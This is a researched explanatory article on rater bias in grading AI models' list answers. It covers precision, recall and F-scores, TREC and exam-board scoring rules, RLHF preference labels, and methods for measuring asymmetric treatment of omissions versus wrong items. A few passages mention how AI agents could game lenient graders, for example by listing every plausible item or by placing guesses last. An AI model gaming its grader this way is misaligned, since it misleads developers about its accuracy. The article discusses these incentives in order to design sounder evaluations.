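# Rater bias in grading list answers from AI models

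## What does it mean for a rater of list answers to be biased?

Companies that build AI language models pay people to grade the models' answers, and they train later versions on the grades. Some questions call for a list, such as the films that won an award over a span of years or the drugs that interact with a given medicine. A list answer can include an item that does not belong or omit one that does. Raters are biased if they treat these two errors differently when nothing in the task justifies it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests human raters for exactly this bias. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from sources such as people who review AI-drafted text and tests on AI graders.

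### Two answers with two errors each

A *list question* is a question whose full answer is a set of items, in any order. One question in *ListQA*, a benchmark of 9,045 list questions (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), is which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. The *reference set*, the items the grader accepts as correct, has four films. One model named three of them, but it left out *Kanarie* (an *omission*) and added *Wonderlus*, which was nominated in 2017 but did not win (an *over-inclusion*).

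Two numbers describe such an answer. *Precision* is the share of listed items that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the reference set that the answer lists. For the film answer both are 3/4. *F1* combines them into one score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean can never exceed twice the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot get a good F1 by listing everything it can think of.

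For example, a question might have ten correct items. Answer A lists eight of them and nothing else, while Answer B lists all ten plus two wrong ones.

| | Correct items listed | Wrong items | Missing items | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.889 |
| Answer B | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.833 | 1.000 | 0.909 |

Each answer has two errors, but B scores slightly higher. The reason is clearer if we write the formula as F1 = 2C / (2C + E), where C is the number of correct items listed and E is the number of errors of either kind. E is 2 for both answers, but C is 8 for A and 10 for B. An omission adds an error and also removes a correct item, while an over-inclusion only adds an error. So even F1, which weights precision and recall equally, penalizes omissions slightly more than over-inclusions. Other scoring rules weigh the two errors very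 differently.

Both errors are common in practice. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that search the web on 900 research tasks, many of them list questions. The agent with the best F1 returned exactly the reference set on 66.09 per cent of the tasks. On another 10.30 per cent it found everything but added something extra, and on 9.95 per cent it found nothing correct. On the remaining tasks, about 14 per cent, it found only part of the set and sometimes included wrong items.

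### From a rating to a trained model

A rater's opinion of A and B matters because it can affect how the trained model answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the usual training method, describes how this happens. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions and have it write several answers to each of many prompts. Raters compare the answers, and each comparison produces a *preference label*, which records which of two answers the rater judged better. The developers then use the labels to train a second model, the *reward model*, to give any new answer a single score. In the last step, the first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No rater has to read these new answers, so the raters' preferences affect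 the final model through the reward model's predictions of what they would have liked.

Some early projects gave raters an eight-point scale, with a strong preference for one answer at each end, but, as Lambert notes, the developers still reduced the result to a binary signal for training. This discarded the strength of the preference, so a rater who finds A slightly better leaves the same label as one who finds B dreadful. Since A and B differ by only 0.02 on F1, a slight leaning is enough to decide which is recorded as better. Over thousands of such pairs, careless mistakes in both directions would partly cancel, but a leaning that most raters share would not.

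Lambert warns that biases in preference data pass easily to the final model, such as preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery. Extending his warning to omissions and over-inclusions is an inference. Developers also increasingly use language models instead of human raters to judge answers. Lambert reports that academic work finds model labels perform about as well as human ones, but that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

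### Noticing and weighing

A rater may prefer A to B for either of two reasons. The rater may have noticed B's two wrong items but not that A lacked two correct ones. A difference in how often a rater notices the two kinds of error is a *noticing bias*. Or the rater may have noticed all four errors and penalised the wrong items more. This is a *weighing bias* if the difference in penalty is larger than the task justifies.

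There is a simple reason to suspect the first. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that a reviewer can see a wrongly included item in the answer and challenge it, but has to redo the author's work to discover an omission. They tested this on language models acting as reviewers, so it is only a plausible mechanism for people.

*QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022), an older benchmark, used people both to check listed items and to look for missing ones. For the first job, 24 crowd workers checked 30,259 proposed answers, one at a time, each shown with its question and a link to the Wikipedia page containing the evidence. For the second, one author took 200 questions and searched for up to 12 minutes on each, with no guarantee of completeness, since that would have meant reviewing all of Wikipedia. The team also slipped wrong answers into 10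 per cent of the crowd workers' cases to weed out people who failed to catch them. That check could not show whether a worker was good at spotting omissions, because a worker who sees one proposed answer at a time has no way to report that another is missing. None of this measures how people grade a whole list, but it does suggest that a rater with a few minutes per answer will need much less time to check B's twelve items than to find A's two gaps.

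The two biases can't be distinguished from a grade alone. In an invented example, one rater catches nine in ten over-inclusions but only three in ten omissions, and takes off one point for every error caught. A second rater catches nine in ten of both, but takes off a full point for an over-inclusion and only a third of a point for an omission. Both raters take an average of 1.8 points off answer B and 0.6 off answer A. Giving the first rater the reference set would probably fix the problem. The second would keep grading the same way, and may not be making a mistake.

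### Bias by what standard?

Whether the second rater is making a mistake depends on the question. Suppose a pharmacist asks which of a patient's medicines interact with a new one. A missed interaction can put the patient in hospital, while an unnecessary warning usually leads only to a phone call. A rater who penalizes the omission ten times as heavily as the unnecessary warning understands the list's purpose. The same ratio would seem odd for a list of films, where an extra title causes a minute of irritation. Unequal penalties are therefore not a bias in themselves, and anyone who calls them biased has to say what the penalties should have been.

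Published grading instructions do specify this. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing question answering in companies, includes a completeness prompt that defines the score as the number of reference points the answer covers divided by the total, so A would get 0.8 and B 1.0. *GroUSE* (2024), a benchmark for testing graders, contains a completeness scale from 1 to 5 on which unrelated information doesn't affect the grade. Both instructions cover only completeness, and both are written for a model grader, though a person could use them too. B is the better answer under either instruction and under F1, so a rater who ranks A first departs from the standard. But the same rater would be correctly following an instruction to rank answers first by whether they contain anything false.

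Often there is no such instruction, which makes bias harder to define. Failures of noticing are still errors by the rater's own standard. If a rater would have switched to B on learning about A's two gaps, the label misstates that rater's preference. Weighing is less clear. Developers collect human preferences precisely because people find it hard to write down what they want, so one could argue that a rater who dislikes false items more than gaps is supplying the information the company is paying for. This argument has some force, but the rater is usually not the person who will use the list, and Lambert counts it among the open questions whether preferences from paid professionals carry over to users.

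### Three kinds of extra item

Describing B as having "two wrong ones" is too coarse for judging a rater, because an answer can include items outside the reference set for quite different reasons.

An item in a list answer may be false. Gupta and colleagues give the examples of an agent that includes Pluto in a list of planets and another that names Vermont alongside New Hampshire as a state that borders Maine.

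An item in a list answer may be true but irrelevant to the question. If an agent asked who won the 1994 World Cup replies "Brazil and Italy", it is wrong about Italy. If it had written that Brazil won and Italy lost the final, the mention of Italy would be true but unrequested. The wording around an item can therefore determine whether the item is false or only irrelevant, and a grader who only compares names with a reference set will miss the difference. Under the completeness scale in *GroUSE*, a rater should not deduct points for the true mention of Italy. A rater who values brevity might still mark it down, with some justification, but for padding rather than error.

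An item may also be correct but missing from the reference set, because reference sets are incomplete. Amouyal and colleagues searched for further correct answers to their 200 questions and found some for 70 per cent of them. The median number of additions was 2, the mean 3.13 and the maximum 16. The longer reference sets raised the precision of every model they re-scored but did not change the models' ranking. That is reassuring for comparing models, but much less so for judging a rater on a single list. Newer benchmarks have the same weakness. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran built each reference answer from one Wikipedia table and checked for missing items only against that table, and they acknowledge that a model would be penalised for a valid item that the table lacks. Chen and colleagues report a similar problem with synonyms. In one of their tests, a genuine synonym is marked wrong if it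 is missing from WordNet, the dictionary database behind the test.

This can overturn the verdict on A and B. If B's two "wrong" items are in fact correct, the true set has twelve members. B has all twelve, for an F1 of 1.0, while A has only eight and drops to 0.8. The gap between the answers grows from 0.02 to 0.20. A rater who strongly preferred B would have looked too lenient about over-inclusions under the original reference set, but turns out to have known more than the people who compiled it. *WinSyn* allows for this with a completeness prompt that tells the grader not to penalise additional correct information. The grader then has to establish, without the reference, that the additional information is correct.

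### Content and layout

A rater's attitude to the contents of a list is also separate from their attitude to the list format. Many people like bullet points, and Lambert names formatting habits among the biases in preference data. A rater who likes bullet points would prefer answer A in bullets to the same eight items in a sentence, although both versions have the same precision and recall.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran score content and layout separately. One of their measures checks whether each reference item appears anywhere in the model's text, even if the text isn't a list. Another checks only whether the answer has the layout requested in the prompt. Good layout doesn't guarantee good content. One version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with 122 billion parameters, scored 82.2 out of 100 on layout and 18.9 on their main F1 measure. A rater who goes by appearance would score that model's answers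 far too highly.

A and B must have the same layout before a rater's preference between them can reveal anything about omissions and over-inclusions. Even with the same layout, B has twelve lines and A has eight, so a rater who likes long answers could choose B without checking any of the items.

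## How do scoring rules treat extra and missing items?

Any rule that turns a list answer into a single grade sets how many extra items are as bad as one missing item. Sometimes the people who write the rule choose this ratio deliberately, and sometimes it follows from a formula they picked for other reasons. The published rules differ so much that either answer A (eight of the ten correct items and nothing else) or answer B (all ten plus two wrong ones) can score higher, depending on the rule.

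### The weight in the F-score

F1 belongs to a family of F-scores with a weight, beta (β), that shifts the emphasis between precision and recall:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β at 1 this is F1. A higher β favours recall and a lower one favours precision. People usually describe F2 as treating recall as twice as important as precision, but the effect is larger for anyone counting items. With C correct items listed, X over-inclusions and M omissions, the same formula becomes:

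Fβ = (1 + β²)C / ((1 + β²)C + X + β²M)

An over-inclusion adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction, while an omission adds β², so an omission has four times the weight of an over-inclusion under F2 and nine times under F3. Each omission also lowers C, as it does under F1.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong items that would cost as much as A's two omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0.5 | 0.952 | 0.862 | 0.6 |
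| F1 | 0.889 | 0.909 | 2.5 |
| F2 | 0.833 | 0.962 | 10 |
| F3 | 0.816 | 0.980 | 22.5 |
| Right minus wrong | 8 | 8 | 2 |

The last column shows how many wrong items must be added to a list of all ten correct items to lower its score to A's. Under F2, the complete list ties with A after ten wrong items are added. Under F0.5, a single wrong item puts it behind A. A and B tie when β is about 0.89, so setting β to 0.85 instead of 1 would reverse their order.

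The simplest rule, in the bottom row, adds a point for each right item and subtracts one for each wrong item, so leaving out a right item always lowers the score as much as adding a wrong one. Under the F-scores, each further omission lowers the score more than the last. Leaving out one item of ten lowers F1 about as much as adding 1.1 wrong items to a complete list, but leaving out five lowers it as much as adding ten.

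### Lists graded by people at TREC

People have graded list answers for decades at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *QA List Evaluation*, a NIST slide from the 2001 round, gives the score as the number of distinct instances in the answer divided by a target number. With a target of ten, A would get 0.8 and B 1.0. The formula has no term for wrong items, so B would keep its perfect score even with fifty of them, unless the length of the list were limited. To prevent one form of cheating, NIST counted only the leftmost candidate when a single answer string named several, so "China, Russia, Cuba agreed" counted only as China.

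By 2004 TREC was scoring lists with F1. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* describes 55 list questions, such as which books Franz Kafka wrote. Each had between 2 and 41 known answers, with an average of 8.8. Precision was the number of correct, distinct responses divided by the total number of responses, so repeating a book lowered it as much as naming a book by another author.

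The same evaluation weighed extra items against missing ones very differently for open requests for anything else of interest about the subject. An assessor listed the interesting facts and marked some as vital, and the score was F3. Because nobody can count every claim in a free-text answer, the evaluation used length to estimate precision. Each matched fact added 100 characters to the answer's allowance, and precision fell once the answer exceeded that allowance. An answer that matched five facts in 1,000 characters had a precision of 0.5. With full recall, it still scored 0.909, whereas an answer within its allowance but with a recall of 0.5 scored only 0.526. Excess text lowered the score equally whether it was false, irrelevant or merely wordy.

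For list questions, TREC's assessors judged the individual responses, and the formula applied these rates. The assessors also didn't have to spot omissions while reading an answer, because the reference set combined the correct responses from all the competing systems with the items an assessor had found while writing the question. This leaves much less room for bias in how people notice or weigh errors than asking a person for an overall grade, although this is an inference from the procedure that NIST did not test.

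The grading wasn't perfectly consistent. Some research groups submitted the same list answers in two separate entries, which gave Voorhees 15 pairs of identical sets. Only seven pairs received identical average scores. The differences were small, at most 0.006, though in one pair the assessors had judged seven questions differently. Voorhees does not separate these disagreements by type of error.

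### Extra answers in school exams

Exam boards face a similar problem when a student gives more answers than a question asks for. AQA's *AS and A-level Chemistry*, marking guidance from an English exam board, uses the principle "right + wrong = wrong". Each error cancels one correct response, and a student whose errors equal or exceed the marks available gets nothing. If the question asked for ten items, B would lose two of its ten marks and tie with A on 8. AQA (2023) applies the same principle to tick boxes in its science exams for 16-year-olds. A student who ticks three boxes when the question asks for two gets at most one mark, even if two of the three are correct.

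The chemistry rule is more lenient than subtracting the number of wrong items from the number of right ones, because it applies only when a student gives more answers than the question requires. If a question requires ten answers, a student who gives eight right and two wrong keeps all eight marks, while subtraction would leave six. Students can therefore guess without penalty up to the tenth answer, but can lose marks for guesses after that. The Welsh board WJEC uses a similar rule for tick boxes on paper, deducting a mark for every tick beyond the number requested, to a minimum of zero.

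OCR, another English board, tells examiners to mark only the set number of short answers. B's grade could then depend on the order of its list. If the examiner marks the first ten items, B gets 10 when its two wrong items come last and 8 when both are among the first ten. That is odd for a question whose answer has no order, and it would reward a model for putting its guesses last.

An exam board can also set the penalty separately for each wrong answer it expects. Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* explains two labels for this purpose. NOT marks a wrong answer that cancels an otherwise correct one, and IGNORE marks an answer that the examiner should disregard. AQA likewise tells its examiners not to penalise neutral extras. The board thus decides in advance which extra items are harmful, so examiners don't have to decide alone while marking.

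### When nobody knows the full set

These exam rules work because the question states how many answers to give. For many questions people ask AI models, nobody knows that number. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as infeasible to define every fact that a long answer to an open question should contain.

 

F1@K avoids this with a fixed quota. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2024 alongside LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. Precision is the share of an answer's facts that a search for evidence supports. Recall is the number of supported facts divided by a chosen number K, capped at 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two.

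Whether A or B scores higher depends on K. If K is 10, their scores are the same as under F1, and B leads. If K is 9, A's score rises to 0.941 and B's doesn't change. If K is 8, A gets a perfect score despite its two omissions. Once an answer has K supported facts, adding more doesn't raise recall. If the answer contains errors, adding more still raises the score a little, because the errors become a smaller share of the answer.

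Developers set K in different ways. *VERISCORE* (2024), a method for checking long answers, uses the median number of facts in the responses of all the models tested. The penalty for an omission therefore depends on how much the other models wrote, and adding several terse models to the comparison could make a short answer look complete. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), the task is to include exactly the claims supplied in the prompt, so K is the number of those claims.

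Without a list of the facts an answer should contain, F1@K counts how many true facts the answer has but doesn't check which ones are missing. An answer about a drug could reach K facts by describing the drug's history and still omit its most dangerous interaction. *Beyond Precision* (2026) extracts a reference set of facts from documents retrieved for the question, then measures how much of the set the answer covers, giving more weight to important facts. However, this reference set may also be incomplete.

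### Separate treatment for extra items

*DeepSearchQA* ranks agents by F1, but Gupta and colleagues also sort each answer into one of four classes: fully correct, fully incorrect, partially correct, and "correct with extraneous answers". A would be partially correct, and B would be correct with extraneous answers.

One class is reserved for answers that contain every correct item plus some wrong ones. Answers that only omit items have no class of their own, because the partially correct class also includes answers with wrong items. A list with nine of ten correct items and no wrong ones is therefore in the same class as a list with one correct item and twenty wrong ones. The class percentages show how often an agent added items to a complete list, but not how often it only left items out.

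The rate also changes with the type of question. On a question with only one correct answer, Gupta and colleagues treat any second candidate as a failure. The World Cup answer "Brazil and Italy" therefore gets 0, although the ordinary F1 formula would give it 0.667. Their model grader does not set either rate. It is prompted to mark each reference item as present or absent and then list any "excessive answers". A formula combines these judgements into a score, much as one did with the judgements of TREC's assessors.

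In *HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026), by contrast, extra findings don't change the grade unless they contradict the reference answer. The benchmark tests AI agents that analyse data from published biology studies. An agent might find something true that the original study didn't report, and it would be unreasonable to mark it down for that. The model grader therefore breaks the reference answer into separate facts and checks whether the agent's answer contains each one.

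The grades run from 1 to 5. Suppose that A and B are answers to one of these questions, each item is a finding, and the agent has backed every finding with figures from the dataset. A would get a 4, which allows missing facts but no incorrect ones. B would get a 5 if its two extra findings are compatible with the reference. If the grader decides that they contradict it, B can get at most a 3, the highest grade whose description allows contradictions. So B scores above or below A depending on a judgement that is hard to make for lists, because an extra gene contradicts a list of ten genes only if the list claims to be complete.

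When extra items carry no penalty, an agent has an incentive to name every plausible gene and get credit for the right ones. To prevent this, Panigrahi and colleagues also require the grader to downgrade a correct fact from present to partial if it appears only in a long list of plausible options without support from the dataset. The correct items lose credit because the list around them makes them look like guesses.

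### What the instructions leave to the rater

Some grading instructions don't cover wrong extras. In *AI-assisted Automated Short Answer Grading of Handwritten University Level Mathematics Exams*, Liu, Chatain and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could grade handwritten answers to a mock exam from 54 first-year students at ETH Zurich. For each grading rule, one version of the prompt asked GPT-4 whether the student's answer included the required solution. In some versions of the test, the prompt also told it to ignore additional information irrelevant to that rule, mainly so that it wouldn't be confused by crossed-out formulas or work that belonged to a later rule.

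Liu and colleagues write that it is unclear how to grade a student who adds something wrong that no grading rule mentions, and that the rules for human graders don't cover this case either. Suppose a question asks for the roots of a polynomial, which are 1, 2i and −2i, and a student lists those three plus 3. The answer includes the solution, so a literal reading of the prompt would give full credit, but a mathematician could reasonably object that the set of roots is wrong. Liu and colleagues judged GPT-4 against the human grades, so whatever the human graders decided in such cases counted as correct.

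Instructions for preference labels can leave even more for raters to decide. In 2022 OpenAI published the instructions it had used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters were to consider whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. OpenAI had them put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A missing item mainly makes an answer less helpful, and a false one makes it less truthful, so the change plausibly favoured B in the training data and A in the evaluations. This is an inference, because a false item can also make an answer less helpful, and the instructions did not specify how many missing items should count as much as one false item.

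A rater who has no set rate for weighing omissions against false items has to choose one. A rater who has noticed every error in A and B, and cares about nothing else, will choose B if omissions seem worse and A if false items seem worse. The developer can't tell from that choice whether the next rater will use the same rate.

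## How can a rater's asymmetry be measured?

Researchers can measure separately whether a rater notices errors and how heavily the rater weighs each one, since a choice between answers A and B doesn't reveal either. To measure noticing, they plant known errors in lists and count how many the rater reports. To measure weighing, they point out every error before asking for a grade or a choice.

### Planting known errors

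Chen and colleagues built a planted-error test for AI reviewers, and the same design would work for people. It uses three versions of each list. For the question with ten correct items, the clean version lists all ten, the second adds two wrong items (answer B), and the third leaves out two right ones (answer A). The reviewer gets one version at a time, with an instruction to name anything to remove and anything to add. A wrong item counts as caught if the reviewer says to remove it, and a deleted item counts as recovered if the reviewer says to add it.

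A human rater should see only one version of each list, because anyone who remembers the ten-item version can find the gaps without searching. Researchers can rotate the versions among raters so that every list still appears in all three.

The planted errors also have to be about equally hard to find. Adding Paris to a list of planets would make raters look excellent at catching over-inclusions, and deleting Earth would do the same for omissions. Chen and colleagues planted near misses, such as an antonym in a list of synonyms. A researcher could instead use the same item for both errors. For example, *Wonderlus*, the losing nominee from the film question, can be wrongly added to a list of winners or wrongly deleted from a list of losing nominees. If raters catch the first error more often than the second, the film's obscurity can't be the whole explanation.

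Even then, finding an omission usually takes knowledge that the rater may not have. Chen and colleagues removed this obstacle in a second set of questions, which showed the reviewer 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that fit. The reviewer could find any omission by scanning the 15 words. A person who does well on these lists but misses omissions in lists of films probably lacks knowledge or time to search, rather than attention.

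Deleting an item is harder when a list comes with prose around it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, planted errors in clinical notes to test AI judges. They made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and only 71 passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. An omission from a list answer can be similarly noticeable, for instance if the opening line mentions ten films but the list has only eight.

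### Subtracting the false alarms

A rater who says "something is missing" about every list will catch every omission. This habit shows up on lists with no errors, where any error the rater reports is a false alarm. The usual correction subtracts the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, separately for each kind of error.

In an invented example, a rater reviews 100 lists of each version and records whether each list contains anything that doesn't belong and whether anything is missing.

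| | "Something doesn't belong" | "Something is missing" |
|---|---|---|
| Lists with that error | 70 | 60 |
| Clean lists | 10 | 45 |
| Difference | 60 | 15 |

Going by the first row, the rater notices omissions almost as well as over-inclusions. But the rater also reports omissions in nearly half of the complete lists, so most of those 60 reports are poor evidence that a list is incomplete. Subtracting the false-alarm rate can also make an apparent bias disappear. If the detection rates were 80 and 50 per cent and the false-alarm rates 40 and 10 per cent, both differences would be 40 points.

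The correction had a large effect in Chen and colleagues' test. On the lists with a mechanical rule, GPT-5.1 recovered 64 per cent of the omissions but also proposed additions to 54 per cent of the clean lists. The difference is 9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −1 to 20, so the model may have had no real ability to detect omissions on those lists.

One measure of asymmetry is the corrected rate for over-inclusions divided by the corrected rate for gaps. For the rater in the table, this ratio is 4, meaning that the rater notices over-inclusions four times as well as gaps. Chen and colleagues avoid leading with this ratio because the denominator may be close to zero. If the rater had reported a gap in 55 clean lists instead of 45, the ratio would have risen from 4 to 12.

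The two rates being subtracted should also count the same thing. In Chen and colleagues' scoring, a reviewer gets credit for an omission only by naming the deleted item, but any addition to a clean list counts as a false alarm. Proposing some extra word is much easier than guessing the deleted one, so the subtraction can overcorrect. On the synonym lists it gave −27 points for omissions, which doesn't mean the reviewer would have done better by guessing. Asking the same yes-or-no question about every list, as in the invented example, avoids the problem, although a rater can then answer "yes" for the wrong reason.

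### Comparing a list with its clean twin

Fox and colleagues also used a measure that needs no separate count of false alarms. *Paired discrimination* is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed version below the clean one, plus half the share of ties. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Suppose a rater grades 100 lists and a flawed version of each, and gives the flawed version a lower grade 50 times, the same grade 30 times and a higher grade 20 times. The result is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. A researcher would calculate this separately for over-inclusions and omissions, then compare the two figures. General harshness affects both versions equally, so it doesn't by itself change the result.

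The grading scale affects the score. A rater who can only pass or fail a list might pass both twins in 90 of 100 pairs and fail only the flawed one in the other 10. This rater never grades a flawed list above its twin but scores only 0.55.

Paired discrimination also doesn't separate noticing a flaw from weighing it. A rater who scores 0.5 on omissions may have missed them all or may have seen them and not minded. A rater who always takes off a tenth of a point gets the same perfect score as one who takes off five points. Fox and colleagues treat the measure as a ceiling on what a judge can do, because in real use nobody has a clean version of the same note to compare with. They therefore also report how often each judge flags a flawed note seen alone and how often it flags a clean one. They call detection usable only when the judge flags flawed notes more often than chance would explain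 and flags no more than 10 per cent of the clean ones.

### Finding the penalties

Weighing is easier to isolate. The researcher marks the wrong items in each list and writes the missing ones underneath, so that noticing no longer matters. The rater then chooses between many pairs of lists with different numbers of errors. A logistic regression can estimate the penalties from these choices:

log(P / (1 − P)) = p(X₂ − X₁) + m(M₂ − M₁)

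P is the probability that the rater prefers the first list to the second, X is the number of over-inclusions in each list, and M is the number of omissions. The regression finds the penalties p and m that best fit the rater's choices. If p were 0.9 and m were 0.3, one over-inclusion would count as much as three omissions. For A against B, the right-hand side would be 0.9 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.2, and the rater would choose A about 77 per cent of the time.

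A quicker method is to look for the point of indifference. The researcher keeps answer A fixed and offers the complete list of ten with one wrong item, then with two, and so on until the rater switches to A. The switching point can be converted into an *implied beta*, the weight at which an F-score would tie the two lists. Suppose a rater can't choose between A and B, whose F-scores are:

Fβ(A) = 8(1 + β²) / (8 + 10β²)

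Fβ(B) = 10(1 + β²) / (12 + 10β²)

Setting them equal and cancelling 1 + β² gives:

8(12 + 10β²) = 10(8 + 10β²)

96 + 80β² = 80 + 100β²

β² = 0.8, so β ≈ 0.89

This rater very slightly favours precision. More generally, for a reference set of R items, if a list with M omissions and no wrong items ties with a complete list that has X wrong items, then β² = X(R − M) / (R × M). A rater who switches to A only when the complete list has five wrong items favours recall, with an implied beta of about 1.41.

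A single tie doesn't show that a rater judges lists by F-score. Someone who grades by the number of right items minus the number of wrong ones is also indifferent between A and B. They are equally indifferent between a list of only five right items and a complete list with five wrong ones, but that tie implies a beta of 0.71. The beta differs because an F-score doesn't describe how this rater judges, not because the rater has become more averse to wrong items. A researcher would discover this only by testing several pairs.

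### Credit for inclusion or a penalty for omission?

Some raters may give a list credit for each right item, while others start from a perfect grade and take points off for each missing item. A rater's choices between answers to the same question can't show which way that rater grades.

Suppose a rater gives a points for each of C correct items, and takes off m for each omission and p for each over-inclusion:

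Grade = aC − mM − pX

Every item in the reference set is either in the answer or missing from it, so C + M is always R. Replacing M with R − C gives:

Grade = (a + m)C − pX − mR

When two lists answer the same question, mR is the same for both and cancels out, so only p and the sum a + m affect the choice. One rater might give a point for each right item and ignore gaps, while another gives no credit for right items and takes off a point for each gap. If both take off a point for each wrong item, the first gives A and B 8 points each and the second gives them −2 each. Although their scores differ, the two raters will rank every pair of answers to that question the same way. The regression's estimate of m is therefore an estimate of a + m, the difference in score between including a right item and leaving it out.

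Whether a rater adds points for right items or subtracts points for missing ones makes no difference to preference labels, because raters compare answers to the same prompt and the winner depends on the total score difference between including an item and omitting it. It does matter for grades on an absolute scale. The first rater gives a list of eight right items 8 points whether the full set has ten items or forty. The second gives it −2 if the full set has ten items and −32 if it has forty.

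To separate the two raters, a researcher needs to change the size of the reference set without changing the list. Suppose a prize has one winner a year, and the list contains the winners from 2011 to 2018. The list is complete if the question asks about those years, but lacks two winners if the question runs to 2020. The first rater would give it the same grade for both periods, and the second would take off two points for the longer one. The researcher should ask about more than two periods, because a rater might instead grade by the proportion of winners named. That grade falls by less with each added year, whereas a fixed penalty for each missing winner lowers the grade by the same amount each year. The method assumes that raters use the grading scale in the same way for short and long periods.

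### Length, order and importance

A rater's liking for long lists is difficult to separate from a tolerance for wrong items. If a rater adds a small bonus for every line, the bonus increases the reward for a right item and offsets part of the penalty for a wrong one. The rater will then look stricter about omissions and more lenient about over-inclusions than they really are. Comparing lists of equal length doesn't solve this, because changing the errors then requires swapping a right item for a wrong one, which adds an omission and an over-inclusion together. Researchers can instead vary the number of words, for example by adding a short description to each item in some of the lists. That would test whether raters like long text, but not whether they like many lines.

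Order is easier to deal with. A wrong item at the end of an alphabetical list is easy to spot, and so is a missing year in a chronological one. Shuffling the items removes both clues. Chen and colleagues shuffled the words in a related experiment, in which models wrote lists instead of reviewing them, and the average F1 changed by only 0.02. People may be more sensitive to order than those models were. Researchers should also switch which of two answers comes first.

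The planted errors also need to be equally important. A test that deletes important items and adds trivial ones will make any sensible rater look biased against omissions. But people and models can disagree about what is important. Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same clinical details, and the models agreed little more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.66. Fox and colleagues caution that the graders and the details also changed between the two runs, so the rubric may not account for all of the improvement. Still, a researcher would do well to decide how important each item is, and write it down, before planting any errors.

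### Errors in the clean lists

All of these methods assume that the clean list has no errors or omissions. Fox and colleagues had hoped to use clinicians' own notes from two public collections as their clean versions. When they checked 98 of these notes against transcripts of the consultations, every one had at least one material discrepancy. The averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, missing facts made up 56 per cent of all discrepancies, whatever their grade.

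Such gaps make a planted-error test understate how well raters catch omissions. If a "clean" list lacks a correct item and a rater points this out, the researcher records a false alarm, which lowers the rater's corrected score for omissions even though the rater was right. A wrong item in the clean list lowers the score for over-inclusions in the same way. Where reference sets are more often incomplete than wrong, the test will therefore exaggerate any tendency to overlook omissions. Lists that follow from a mechanical rule don't have this problem. For other lists, an expert could check the raters' false alarms before counting them, although this takes time.

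### Severe and lenient raters

Some raters give low grades to everything. If a severe rater grades most of the lists with wrong items and a lenient one grades most of the lists with missing items, the average grades will make it look as if raters penalize wrong items more, even if neither rater does.

Exam researchers have statistical models for this. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply one called the many-facet Rasch model to ratings of AI-written summaries. It belongs to item response theory, a family of models that estimate a hidden quality from test answers or grades:

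log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives a summary grade k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next grade down. θ is the quality of the summary, and δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, such as accuracy or coherence. ρ is the rater's severity. τₖ is the rater's own threshold between grades k−1 and k, which allows for raters who avoid the ends of the scale. If one rater's ρ is 1 higher than another's, the severe rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring grades are 37 per cent of the lenient rater's.

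The data came from an OpenAI project in which 15 trained raters graded summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. T5 ranked first among the AI systems on the raw averages. After the adjustment for raters, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept. They fitted the statistical model separately for each system because they couldn't estimate a version that included the system as another term. The new ranking is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of raters matters than that a particular system is best.

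This adjustment works only if the raters' assignments overlap. If one group grades only lists with extra items and another grades only lists with gaps, no model can separate the raters' harshness from the lists' quality. The model above also gives each rater a single severity for every criterion, so it would miss a rater who is severe about accuracy and lenient about coverage. An extended version could estimate each rater's severity separately for the two criteria. The difference between the two estimates would measure how far the rater's relative treatment of the two errors departs from that of the other raters. A leaning shared by all the raters would still look like a feature of the criteria.

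The grading instructions in this project also treated the two errors differently. A summary with any unsupported content, "no matter how small", could get at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy. The coverage scale applied only to important information, so a small omission didn't lower the score. A rater who followed both scales exactly would look biased against additions, and nobody could tell from a severity estimate that the rubric was the cause.

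### What a forced choice hides

A rater may also think that both A and B are acceptable but have to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this situation in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. *Rating indeterminacy* means the instructions leave more than one rating reasonable for the same item. The paper compares a forced choice with a *response set*, in which the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply.

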